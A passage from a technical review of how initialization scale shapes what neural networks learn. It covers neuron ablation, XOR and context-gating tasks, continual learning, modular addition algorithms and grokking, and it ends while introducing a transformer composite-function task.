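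The main reason for caution is the size of the imbalance. Under the usual initialization, |w|² is close to 1 and a² averages 1/m in a layer of m neurons, so nearly every neuron in a wide layer starts with an imbalance near −1. An ordinary seed gives neurons slightly different imbalances, not a mixture of +32 and −32, and Kunin and colleagues left the effect of that small spread to later work. Both allocation results also concern networks with one hidden layer. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending the theory of early alignment to deeper ReLU networks is still very much an open problem.

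### What ablating one neuron measures

Interpretability researchers often judge a neuron's importance by switching it off and measuring how much the output changes, which is called ablation. We can calculate the effect exactly for Wang's two trained networks. The table gives the squared error after ablation as a percentage of the error of a network that always outputs zero.

| Network | Neuron 1 ablated | Any one other neuron ablated | All eight ablated |
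|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 has the whole feature | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The score grows with the square of the share, so each of the eight neurons in the equal network looks negligible. The shares of 80% and 20% in the earlier example would give scores in the ratio 16 to 1, although the starting sums differed only by a factor of two. Ranking the neurons by activity would be even more misleading, because the seven idle neurons keep input weights of length 5.66, against 0.18 for the neuron that carries the feature. Each idle neuron is therefore about 32 times as active as that neuron, but adds nothing to the output.

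Removing the target's direction from every neuron's input weights gives 100% in both networks and in the 45° fit to a linear target. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this kind of test for language models. In that paper, ablating a single unit changed the next-word predictions negligibly because training had spread the feature over many units.

Other language models show similar redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons involved in predicting a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them had little effect, but removing several complementary ones could disrupt the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour. Both papers studied trained models without tracing the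 redundancy back to the starting weights, so they don't test the allocation rule.

The starting weights can also put several features in one neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Even in these networks, random starting weights can make one neuron the closest match for two features, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep both features there. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things is therefore not proof that the network ran out of neurons.

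## Small and large starting weights on exclusive-or and context-dependent tasks

In the allocation results, networks learn the same function but divide it differently among their neurons. On exclusive-or and related tasks, the initialization scale can change which algorithm a network learns, and therefore how it answers on inputs it was not trained on.

### Fitted features and random features

The difference network for XOR computes ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p). One neuron is active only for (1, 0) and the other only for (0, 1), so both output zero for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

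A network whose hidden weights stay close to a random draw can give the same four answers. Suppose the draw produces these three neurons:

ReLU(0.8p − 0.3q), ReLU(−0.5p + 0.9q) and ReLU(0.6p + 0.4q)

Output weights of 3.04, 2.17 and −2.39 combine these random hidden units into the right answer in all four cases, apart from rounding, even though the units were not fitted to XOR. Another draw might give ReLU(0.9p − 0.7q), ReLU(−0.2p + 0.5q) and ReLU(0.3p + 0.8q), for which output weights of 1.61, 4.38 and −1.49 work equally well.

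The random hidden layers could be reused for more functions than the difference network's hidden layer. Two binary inputs allow 16 truth tables. If we change only the output weights and add a constant, either set of random neurons can produce all 16, but the difference network's neurons can produce only eight. They cannot produce AND because (0, 0) and (1, 1), which need the same output for XOR but different outputs for AND, cause the same hidden activity.

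The networks also give different outputs for inputs between the four cases. At p = ½ and q = 1, the difference network outputs 0.5, the first random network 0.04 and the second 0.34. Wider random layers depend less on which weights are drawn, but they still have no feature dedicated to the difference between p and q.

### Exclusive-or on two circles

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained networks on a continuous version of XOR. Each example is a pair of angles, and the network receives the cosine and sine of each. The correct output is 1 if exactly one angle is between 0° and 180°. An angle is in that range when its sine is positive, so the cosines are irrelevant.

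The starting weights came from a normal distribution with varying standard deviation, and the training data left out a square block of angle pairs. The paper does not give the standard deviations, and the limits it prints for the block would cover every possible pair, presumably by mistake. Networks with small and large starting weights both learned the task, but only those with small ones gave the right answers for pairs inside the block.

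The input weights explain the difference. In networks with 100 hidden neurons and small starting weights, the weights on the two cosines ended near zero. The pairs (60°, 60°) and (120°, 120°), for example, have the same sines (0.87) but opposite cosines (0.5 and −0.5). A network that ignores cosines has to give both pairs the same output, so training on one of them is enough.

In networks with large starting weights, each of the four inputs kept its own random direction in the hidden layer, nearly at right angles to the others. The cosines therefore still affected the hidden activity. The input vectors for the two pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a good fit at one pair did not guarantee a good fit at the other.

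Brandon and colleagues also measured the dimension of the hidden activity with the participation ratio. This is the squared sum of the strengths of the activity's directions, divided by the sum of their squared strengths, so it equals n when the activity has n equally strong directions. Across ten seeds, the ratio was lower in the networks with small starting weights.

The curvature of the hidden activity also differed. The angle pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which the network maps into its hidden layer. Ignoring the cosine flattens each circle onto a line, with folds where the sine is 1 or −1. In networks with small starting weights, the curvature peaked at these folds, which lie at the centers of the four regions that the task distinguishes. The other networks had mostly flat surfaces with small bumps in random places. The low dimension and the folds both follow from ignoring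 the cosines, so they are not independent evidence of a different mechanism. The answers inside the block are stronger evidence because they show that the networks compute different things.

Ignoring irrelevant inputs also made the networks with small starting weights more robust to some kinds of noise. When Brandon and colleagues placed the torus in a higher-dimensional space and added noise in every direction, these networks kept more of their accuracy than those with large starting weights, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Noise in the angles affected both kinds of network equally.

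### Exclusive-or along a sequence

XOR extends to longer inputs as parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies a version in which a recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its hidden activity forward between steps. Two states are enough for this task, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches the network between them. A network can also fit the training data with a tree that has a separate state for every sequence. For sequences of up to ten symbols, the tree has 2,047 states, including the starting one.

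A network with 100 ReLU neurons, trained on all sequences of up to ten symbols, first built the complete tree. Around the time its training loss reached zero, the states began to merge, until only a finite set remained that the network could reuse indefinitely. From then on, it also gave correct answers for much longer sequences, in tests up to length 10,000.

States merge because the output changes smoothly with the hidden activity. If two sequences require the same outputs from now on, moving their hidden activity together can be the fastest way to reduce the loss. In a simplified model of two nearby states, van Rossem and Saxe found that such a pair merges if

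C < N·G^(n − m)

where N is the number of continuations of the two sequences in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states. It is below 1, and smaller starting weights make it smaller.

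For n = 0 and m = 6, the power of G is 64 at G = 0.5 and 1.9 at G = 0.9. The network with the smaller starting weights therefore needs about 1/34 as many continuations for the pair to merge. If too few pairs merge, the network keeps a tree that fits the training data, but its answers at length 11 are not guaranteed to be right. Short sequences are the last to merge, so even a network that works at every length may keep some redundant states.

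The model includes only the interaction between two nearby states. It predicts that two states will merge only if they agree on all future outputs, and all 103,460 merged pairs in the experiments met this condition.

### Two tasks in one network

An experiment by Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, shows how the starting scale can affect hidden activity when a cue determines which input matters. They trained networks on images of a blob at one position in a five-by-five grid. The network had to output the blob's horizontal position x, on a scale from −2 to 2, in context A, and its vertical position y in context B. Two extra inputs, A and B, indicated the context, with one set to 1 and the other to 0.

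If x and y were available directly, two neurons could solve the task:

ReLU(x + 3A − 3B) + ReLU(y − 3A + 3B) − 3

In context A, the first neuron gives x + 3 and the second is off, because y − 3 is never positive. In context B, their roles are reversed. The context inputs act as gates that let only the relevant position through.

Flesch and colleagues gave networks of 100 ReLU neurons starting input weights with variances from 0.01 to 3, using 30 random starts at each setting. With small starting weights, the networks learned a version of this gating. Up to about 60% of the hidden neurons responded in only one context, and most of those encoded the position that mattered in that context. The hidden activity for each context stretched along the relevant position and shrank along the other, and the long axes for the two contexts were at right angles.

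With large starting weights, the hidden layer kept the whole grid of positions in both contexts. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a later review, explains that this happens because a random expansion of the inputs roughly preserves how similar they are to one another.

| | Small starting weights | Large starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of hidden activity | One relevant axis per context | Full grid in both contexts |
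| Components that explain 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Learning speed | Slower | Up to ten times as fast |
| Tolerance of noise in the images | Higher | Lower |

Ablation tested whether the networks used these features. In networks with small starting weights, removing the context-specific neurons reduced accuracy to about 70%, the level expected if the network used one compromise rule in both contexts. Removing the neurons that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy. In networks with large starting weights, removing either group had similar effects. These results are stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism than the shape of the hidden activity alone.

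The initialization scale influenced whether gating developed, and the random seed appeared to determine which neurons became specialized. Neurons that started with strong connections of the same sign from both context inputs tended to stay active in both contexts.

### The comparison with brains

Flesch and colleagues then compared the two arrangements with brain activity. They taught 32 people to decide whether to plant trees in two virtual gardens. Whether a tree would grow depended on its leaf density in one garden and its branch density in the other. Accuracy rose from 64% before the main training to 88% in the brain scanner.

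In 31 usable scans, activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and in a region between them, resembled the arrangement that networks learn from small starting weights. Early visual cortex instead responded to branch density in both gardens. People whose frontal and parietal activity separated the tasks more clearly were less influenced by the irrelevant feature when making choices.

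The match was incomplete. The frontal and parietal regions needed 15 to 19 components to explain 95% of the variance, compared with nine in early visual cortex, although just two components were enough to detect the predicted arrangement. Recordings from two macaques were also mixed. One had a similar arrangement, while the other's activity mostly tracked a single feature. (In a correction, the researchers fixed swapped color and motion labels in their figures of the macaque data.)

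Flesch and colleagues present the starting scale as a way to produce different arrangements in a network, not as a model of how brains are initially wired, so none of this implies that brains begin with weak connections.

### Learning a second task

The compact solution can be a disadvantage when the task changes. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained about 3,050 recurrent networks on one task, then on a second, and then tested them on the first again. Each task had six plants, each with a summer and a winter position on a dial. The rule to learn was the fixed angle between the two positions. The second task used new plants, and its angle was the same, slightly different or very different.

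Suppose a plant's winter position is its summer position plus 30° in the first task and plus 150° in the second. A plant from the first task at 40° in summer then belongs at 70° in winter. If the network answers 190° for that plant when it returns to the first task, it has applied the second rule. Korte and colleagues called this interference and estimated how often it happened.

The experiments used the default starting weights multiplied by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2. They compared a single network of 50 neurons with a design that had two separate modules of 25 neurons each, one for each task, which shared only the output layer.

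Both designs learned both tasks at every scale. At large scales, they also retained the first task about equally well. At the smallest scales, the single network had much more interference, and its accuracy on the first task dropped most when the rules were very different. The modular network had little interference at any scale.

Hidden activity used fewer directions when the starting weights were smaller. Korte and colleagues suggest that tasks in a single network then compete for those directions, so learning the second task changes what the first relies on. In modular networks with small starting weights, the directions for the two tasks stayed close together when the rules matched and moved further apart as the rules diverged. This pattern was weaker in the single network.

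The experimenters built the modules into the networks, so the results do not show that small starting weights cause modules to form. Part of the benefit came from routing each task's inputs to its own module, since the benefit shrank when both modules received all the inputs. The main pattern held across different numbers of neurons and layers.

The effects of small starting weights were less simple in these networks than on XOR. Small weights helped networks extend a fixed rule to new inputs, but made a single network more likely to lose an old rule when it learned a new one.

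### Does more feature learning mean better predictions?

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, object to treating feature learning as an explanation of good performance on new data. They distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the internal features change) from its quality (how much the change improves predictions). They measure quality as the error of the network's neural tangent kernel, the linear method a fully lazy network would follow, minus the network's own error.

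Their main test compares networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain nothing that could help with new examples, so a measure of useful features should distinguish the two cases. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, two measures failed to do so: the amount of change in the kernel, and how few last-layer features the output relied on.

The kernel measure seemed to work on staircase functions only when the networks' output was not scaled up. These functions, such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, add up products of inputs coded as −1 or 1. The product z₁z₂ is XOR with its sign reversed. With about 3,000 training examples, the kernel changed more for correct labels than for shuffled ones. This difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the networks' output by 100, which favors lazy training, but the error on new data stayed about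 the same.

This result is stronger evidence against the measure than against feature learning. On staircase functions, ordinary networks trained on more than about 1,000 examples had errors orders of magnitude below those of their kernels, whereas fully lazy networks would have matched their kernels' errors. If the rescaled networks kept this low error, they presumably still learned useful features that the measure missed. Göring and colleagues themselves list XOR-shaped clusters of data among the tasks on which networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods.

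Their objection does rule out concluding that a network has found a general rule from a large change in weights or low-dimensional hidden activity alone, because a network that memorizes shuffled labels can change just as much. But a network can use a different mechanism without predicting any better. The gating result depends on ablation, and the torus result on answers inside an untrained block, so both can hold even if feature learning does not improve predictions in general. Flesch and colleagues left open which of their two kinds of network generalizes better.

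### What else changes with the scale

Scaling the starting weights also changes the size of the gradients, the speed of learning and often the starting output. An experiment that varies only the scale therefore cannot show which of these changes produced the different mechanism. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, an earlier account of the two-task experiments, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) caution that the scale in their own experiments probably affects optimization as well as the dimension of the hidden activity.

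In the blob experiment, the relative scale changed too, because the output weights always started with a variance of 0.01. Each hidden neuron had 27 inputs, so at an input variance of 3, a typical neuron started with input weights of length 9 and an output weight of about 0.1. At an input variance of 0.01, the length was about 0.5. Because turning speed is proportional to a/|w|, neurons with small starting weights initially turned about 17 times as fast for the same error.

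Flesch and colleagues repeated the training at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, and the difference between small and large starting weights remained, so the choice of learning rate did not explain it. When they added a penalty on squared weights, which has the same effect as weight decay in ordinary gradient descent, networks with large starting weights developed the arrangement otherwise seen with small ones instead of the full grid. Whether initialization scale had a lasting effect in this task therefore depended on the rest of the training setup.

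## Modular addition: frequencies, algorithms and delayed generalization

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. This is a standard test task in interpretability because it is small enough for researchers to reconstruct a network's whole method, but they still disagree about whether networks learn one method or several.

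### Addition as rotation

If we place the number j at an angle of j·360°/p on a circle, adding numbers modulo p becomes adding angles. When p = 12, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

The numbers can also go round the circle several times. At frequency k, the number j is at an angle of w·j, where w = k·360°/p. With p = 12 and k = 5, the number 8 is at 120° and the number 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 300°, which is again the position of 2.

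In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. A transformer represents each input number by a learned list of values, called an embedding. In many of the networks, the embeddings formed circles of this kind at a few different frequencies.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues described two ways to get from the circle to the answer. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, has three steps:

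1. Place a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply the coordinates to add the angles. For example, cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb = cos w(a + b).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is largest for the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but does not multiply:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. The result has the direction w(a + b)/2 and the length |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, or the opposite direction if that cosine is negative.
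3. Double the angle, using absolute values.
4. Give each candidate c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos w(a + b − c).

For 8 + 6 on the clock face, the average of the two points is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is the angle for 2, the correct answer. For 1 + 1, the average is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling the angle also gives 60°. The averages of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer has a pair of opposite slices, as in a pizza.

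The doubling works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). In the simplest version of this step that Zhong and colleagues give, 8 + 6 comes out at 62.6° instead of 60°, which is still closest to the angle for 2.

Unlike Clock, Pizza has difficulty with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock face. The average of 2 and 8 is at the centre and has no direction. The average of 3 and 9 is at the same point, even though the first pair sums to 10 and the second to 0. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give weak scores. A network can make up for this with other frequencies, at which different pairs are opposite.

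### Telling the two apart

One of the two measurements Zhong and colleagues used, gradient symmetricity, compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses are identical in the Pizza algorithm because it adds the embeddings first, but in the Clock algorithm the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains when a − b is held fixed. It is low for Pizza, where the score depends on a − b, and higher for Clock. The table gives both measurements for two of their networks, along with the results of a test that kept only the three main circles in the embeddings.

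| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Proposed algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

The two networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that computes how much each input position takes from the others. Attention computes these amounts from the inputs, so it can multiply one input by another, as the Clock algorithm requires. Constant attention only adds the embeddings.

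Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions to find where the learned algorithm switches from Pizza to Clock. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn Clock. As width increased from 32 towards 512, networks needed a higher share of ordinary attention before they tended to learn Clock. They explain that widening strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

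These experiments varied attention, width and depth, but not the initialization scale. The paper's abstract also mentions initializations as a cause of different algorithms, and its limitations section mentions seeds. But the switch it documents between Clock and Pizza came from changing the architecture, so it isn't evidence that larger or smaller starting weights lead a network to learn one or the other. Many networks used neither algorithm in its circular form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

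### How a neuron settles on one frequency

The random initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all input pairs for p = 23. There are 11 possible frequencies, because k and 23 − k give the same cosine wave. Each neuron started with a random mixture of all 11 and ended up with almost entirely one.

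A neuron has one input weight for each number j and one output weight for each possible answer j. He and colleagues write both sets of weights as sums of waves. At frequency k, the input wave has size A and phase φ, and the output wave has size B and phase ψ. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. φ is doubled because the neurons in their analysis square their summed input, and squaring a wave doubles its phase.

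While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron follows its own equations:

- A grows at the rate 2p·A·B·cos D
- B grows at the rate p·A²·cos D
- D changes at the rate −p·(4B − A²/B)·sin D

Both waves grow when D is near zero. If D starts more than 90° from zero, they shrink until D has turned far enough. Growth accelerates because larger waves grow and align faster.

Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with equal wave sizes, A = B, but one starts at D = 0 and the other at D = 90°. By the time the first frequency's output wave has grown a hundredfold, the second's has grown less than fourfold. He and colleagues proved that when all frequencies start with equal sizes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. In simulations with unequal sizes, a larger starting size also helped a frequency win.

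At this stage, according to the equations, halving the size of every starting wave makes each frequency follow the same course at half the speed. The initialization scale therefore sets how long the competition takes, and the seed determines which frequency wins.

This version of modular addition treats all frequencies alike, so the random initialization determines which ones the network learns. In Kunin and colleagues' version, the inputs made some frequencies stronger than others.

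The proof assumes neurons that square their input, small starting weights and training on every pair. With ReLU, neurons develop small components at other frequencies, but the main pattern remains. He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with absolute value or squaring, but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with an activation that returns its input unchanged. The trained network therefore relied on the part of ReLU that gives the same output for z and −z, as squaring and absolute value do.

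### How neurons cancel each other's errors

One neuron is not enough to give the answer. For a squaring neuron with aligned phases, the score that it adds to candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos w(a + b − c) + 2·cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful signal. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase φ. If three neurons share a frequency and have phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, their signals add and their errors cancel. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle.

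This explains a step that earlier work had left open. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling by checking the layer's outputs for all possible inputs, without showing how the neurons achieve it.

The factor in front of the brackets resembles the one in Pizza, and combining frequencies reduces the harm it does. If all frequencies contribute equally, He and colleagues' formula gives every candidate a base score of −1, adds p/2 for the right answer, and adds p/4 for each of 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the right answer 8 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. The right answer always scores highest, and larger weights increase the margin.

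With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, every frequency gets many neurons, so a different seed changes only how the neurons are divided among the frequencies. A network can also solve the task with fewer frequencies, and then the seed can change which features it has. In a constructed network of 128 fixed-size neurons, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, about 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11.

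### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock, Pizza and the solutions of ordinary layered networks are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

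Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. When p is prime, the numbers can't be divided into equal sets this way, but they can still be neighbours on a frequency's circle. With p = 59 and frequency 17, the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than a multiple of 59. At frequency 3, its neighbours are 49 and 30. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets. A neuron with frequency 17 supports 10 along with 3 and 17, and a neuron with frequency 3 supports 10 along with 49 and 30. Because both neurons support 10, it gets the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

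They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If the frequencies are random, the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of the top score with a probability of at least one half when the number of frequencies exceeds

2·ln p / (ln(10π) − 1)

That means four frequencies for p = 59 and six for a modulus ten times as large. In the experiments, the number of learned frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in every architecture except one-layer networks without learned embeddings, which used about p/2 frequencies.

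The strongest evidence for a shared algorithm comes from the first hidden layer. In all the architectures, most neurons in that layer were closely fit by the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with their fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. But in transformers, fitting some neurons in later layers also required a wave in a + b.

### Are Clock and Pizza different mechanisms?

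Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur in practice. If a network used it, the activity after attention would lie on a circle, at the angle of a + b. But in the network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of Clock, the activity of neurons with the same frequency filled a disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces.

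They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs were almost the same for networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention, with a distance of 0.03 between them. The distance was 0.29 between networks that receive the sum of the two embeddings and networks that receive the embeddings side by side.

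The same work also contains evidence of a difference. On gradient symmetricity, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.77, compared with 1.35 for the two networks without attention. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements always separated the transformers, but they did differ on average. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded to a + b directly, which requires the kind of multiplication that defines Clock. (The two kinds of transformer were trained with different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not explain the whole difference.)

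Whether Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms therefore depends on the level of description. Both place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies to single out the answer, but predicting what happens when we remove some of the circles requires a more detailed description. Both networks answer every pair correctly when intact. When circles are removed, the network with constant attention loses accuracy for particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the one with ordinary attention does not.

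### Multiplication in other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups and proposed that the networks all use representations. A representation assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate representation.

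They concluded that all their networks used the same general algorithm, but that the set of representations changed from seed to seed. They call this weak universality. Under strong universality, the specific features would also be the same. If they are right, the networks differ only in which equivalent features they learn, like the two counters for XOR.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different algorithm for reorderings. They found neurons that received nearly the same input from every element within each coset of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, and its cosets are equal-sized sets that together make up the full group. For example, a subgroup of 20 reorderings divides the 120 into six cosets. For more than 99% of the neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over the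 whole group, and for most of these it hardly varied within cosets at all. A network can identify the answer by combining information about which cosets contain it.

McCracken and colleagues see this as refuting the earlier proposal and conjecture that cosets and approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also worked towards a common account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

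The representation and coset descriptions overlap. Any function on a finite group is a weighted sum of entries from representation matrices, so finding representations in a network doesn't rule out cosets. For example, when adding modulo 6, a wave of frequency 2 has the same value at j and j + 3, so we can describe a neuron that follows this wave by its frequency or by the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. To decide between the algorithms, researchers have to show how the network combines its neurons. McCracken and colleagues tested their conjecture only on modular addition.

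### Why large starting weights delay generalization

When researchers hold some pairs out of training, the network often answers all its training pairs correctly long before it can answer the held-out ones. This delayed generalization, in which accuracy on the held-out pairs often rises abruptly, is called grokking.

The initialization scale strongly affects the delay. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with the standard starting weights multiplied by a factor α. Increasing α or weakening weight decay lengthened the delay. They also describe earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues (*Omnigrok*, 2023), in which large starting weights with slight weight decay produced grokking on other tasks, including MNIST digits and film reviews. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) found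 in *Why Do You Grok?* that small enough starting weights can eliminate the delay on modular addition.

In Lyu and colleagues' theory, the delay is of order ln(α)/λ, where α is the initialization scale and λ is the strength of weight decay. The delay reflects how long weight decay takes to shrink the weights. At λ = 0.001, shrinking them tenfold takes about 2,300 units of time, and shrinking them a hundredfold takes about 4,600. Halving λ doubles both times.

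In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain the delay as a transition from the lazy regime to the rich one. In the lazy regime, the network's random features can fit the training pairs but help little with new ones, so the network generalizes only when its features begin to adapt. In a two-layer network trained on a quadratic function, multiplying the output by a constant had much the same effect as enlarging the starting weights. They also observed grokking on modular addition under plain gradient descent while the weights were growing, so shrinking weights cannot be the only cause.

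The explanation is harder to test in transformers. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that with adaptive optimizers, which set a separate step size for each weight, changing the output scale also changes how the weights update. The effect of output scale can then be confused with the effects of other training settings.

If training stops early, two networks that differ only in initialization scale can end up with different mechanisms, as can also happen on the plateaus of deep networks. In modular addition, training accuracy doesn't show the difference, because a network that has mostly memorized also answers every training pair correctly.

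### Stages of grokking

He and colleagues divide grokking into three stages, based on a run with p = 23 and three quarters of the pairs used for training. In the first stage, the network memorizes the training pairs and treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs already reaches about 70%, but only because about three quarters of them have their mirror image in the training set, and it fails on all the others.

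In the second stage, the weights keep growing while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the held-out loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates, the weights shrink, and accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

Neurons start to concentrate on single frequencies during the first stage, while the network is still memorizing. This doesn't fit a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features stay fixed until the network has fitted the training pairs.

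Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that the later change may be barely visible in the training loss. They trained 20 networks with p = 31, using an optimizer whose steps keep a fixed length even when the gradient is small. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

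Part of the delay in generalization came from the network's output layer, which was slow to make good use of the hidden features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the same hidden activity, using only the training pairs, and this layer reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

Other accounts divide the process differently. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) describes an early stage, in which large gradients drive the network to memorize, followed by a late stage and an equilibrium. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes synchronization followed by differentiation in small transformers, and cautions that these stages may be specific to modular arithmetic. The papers measure different things, so their stages do not yet form one agreed sequence.

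### Changing only the starting scale

No published experiment seems to vary only the initialization scale and then test whether a network has learned Clock or Pizza. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Grokking vs. Learning*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, changing only a factor that multiplied all the starting weights. Above a factor of about 0.4 the networks grokked, and below it they learned the training and held-out pairs at nearly the same time.

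The networks that grokked and those that didn't both learned sine and cosine waves. Manning-Coe and colleagues scored how concentrated each neuron was on a single frequency. A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally scores 1/2. The average score was 0.43 with grokking and 0.53 without.

Among networks that did not grok, those with smaller starting weights kept their accuracy with more of their weights set to zero, although their training loss was higher. This effect disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. Among networks that grokked, the starting scale made no clear difference.

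In this experiment, the starting scale changed how long generalization was delayed and how compactly the network stored its features, but not the kind of feature it learned. The experiment doesn't show whether starting scale affects the choice between Clock and Pizza, because the network had no attention with which to multiply its inputs. A direct test would vary the starting scale in transformers whose mix of constant and ordinary attention is close to the point where the learned algorithm switches from Pizza to Clock.

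## Transformers that compose or memorize, depending on starting scale

Simpler arithmetic than modular addition gives clearer evidence about starting scale. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which two learned methods give different answers to a held-out question. The starting scale influenced which answer a transformer gave.

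### A question with two reasonable answers

Each input is a sequence of nine tokens (symbols). Two neighbouring tokens, called anchors, stand for operations, and the rest are numbers from 20 to 99. There are four anchors:

- 1 means "add 5"
- 2 means "add 1"
- 3 means "subtract 2"
- 4 means "subtract 8"

The network has to apply both operations to the number just before the anchors and ignore the other numbers. If 23 comes before anchors 1 and 2, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

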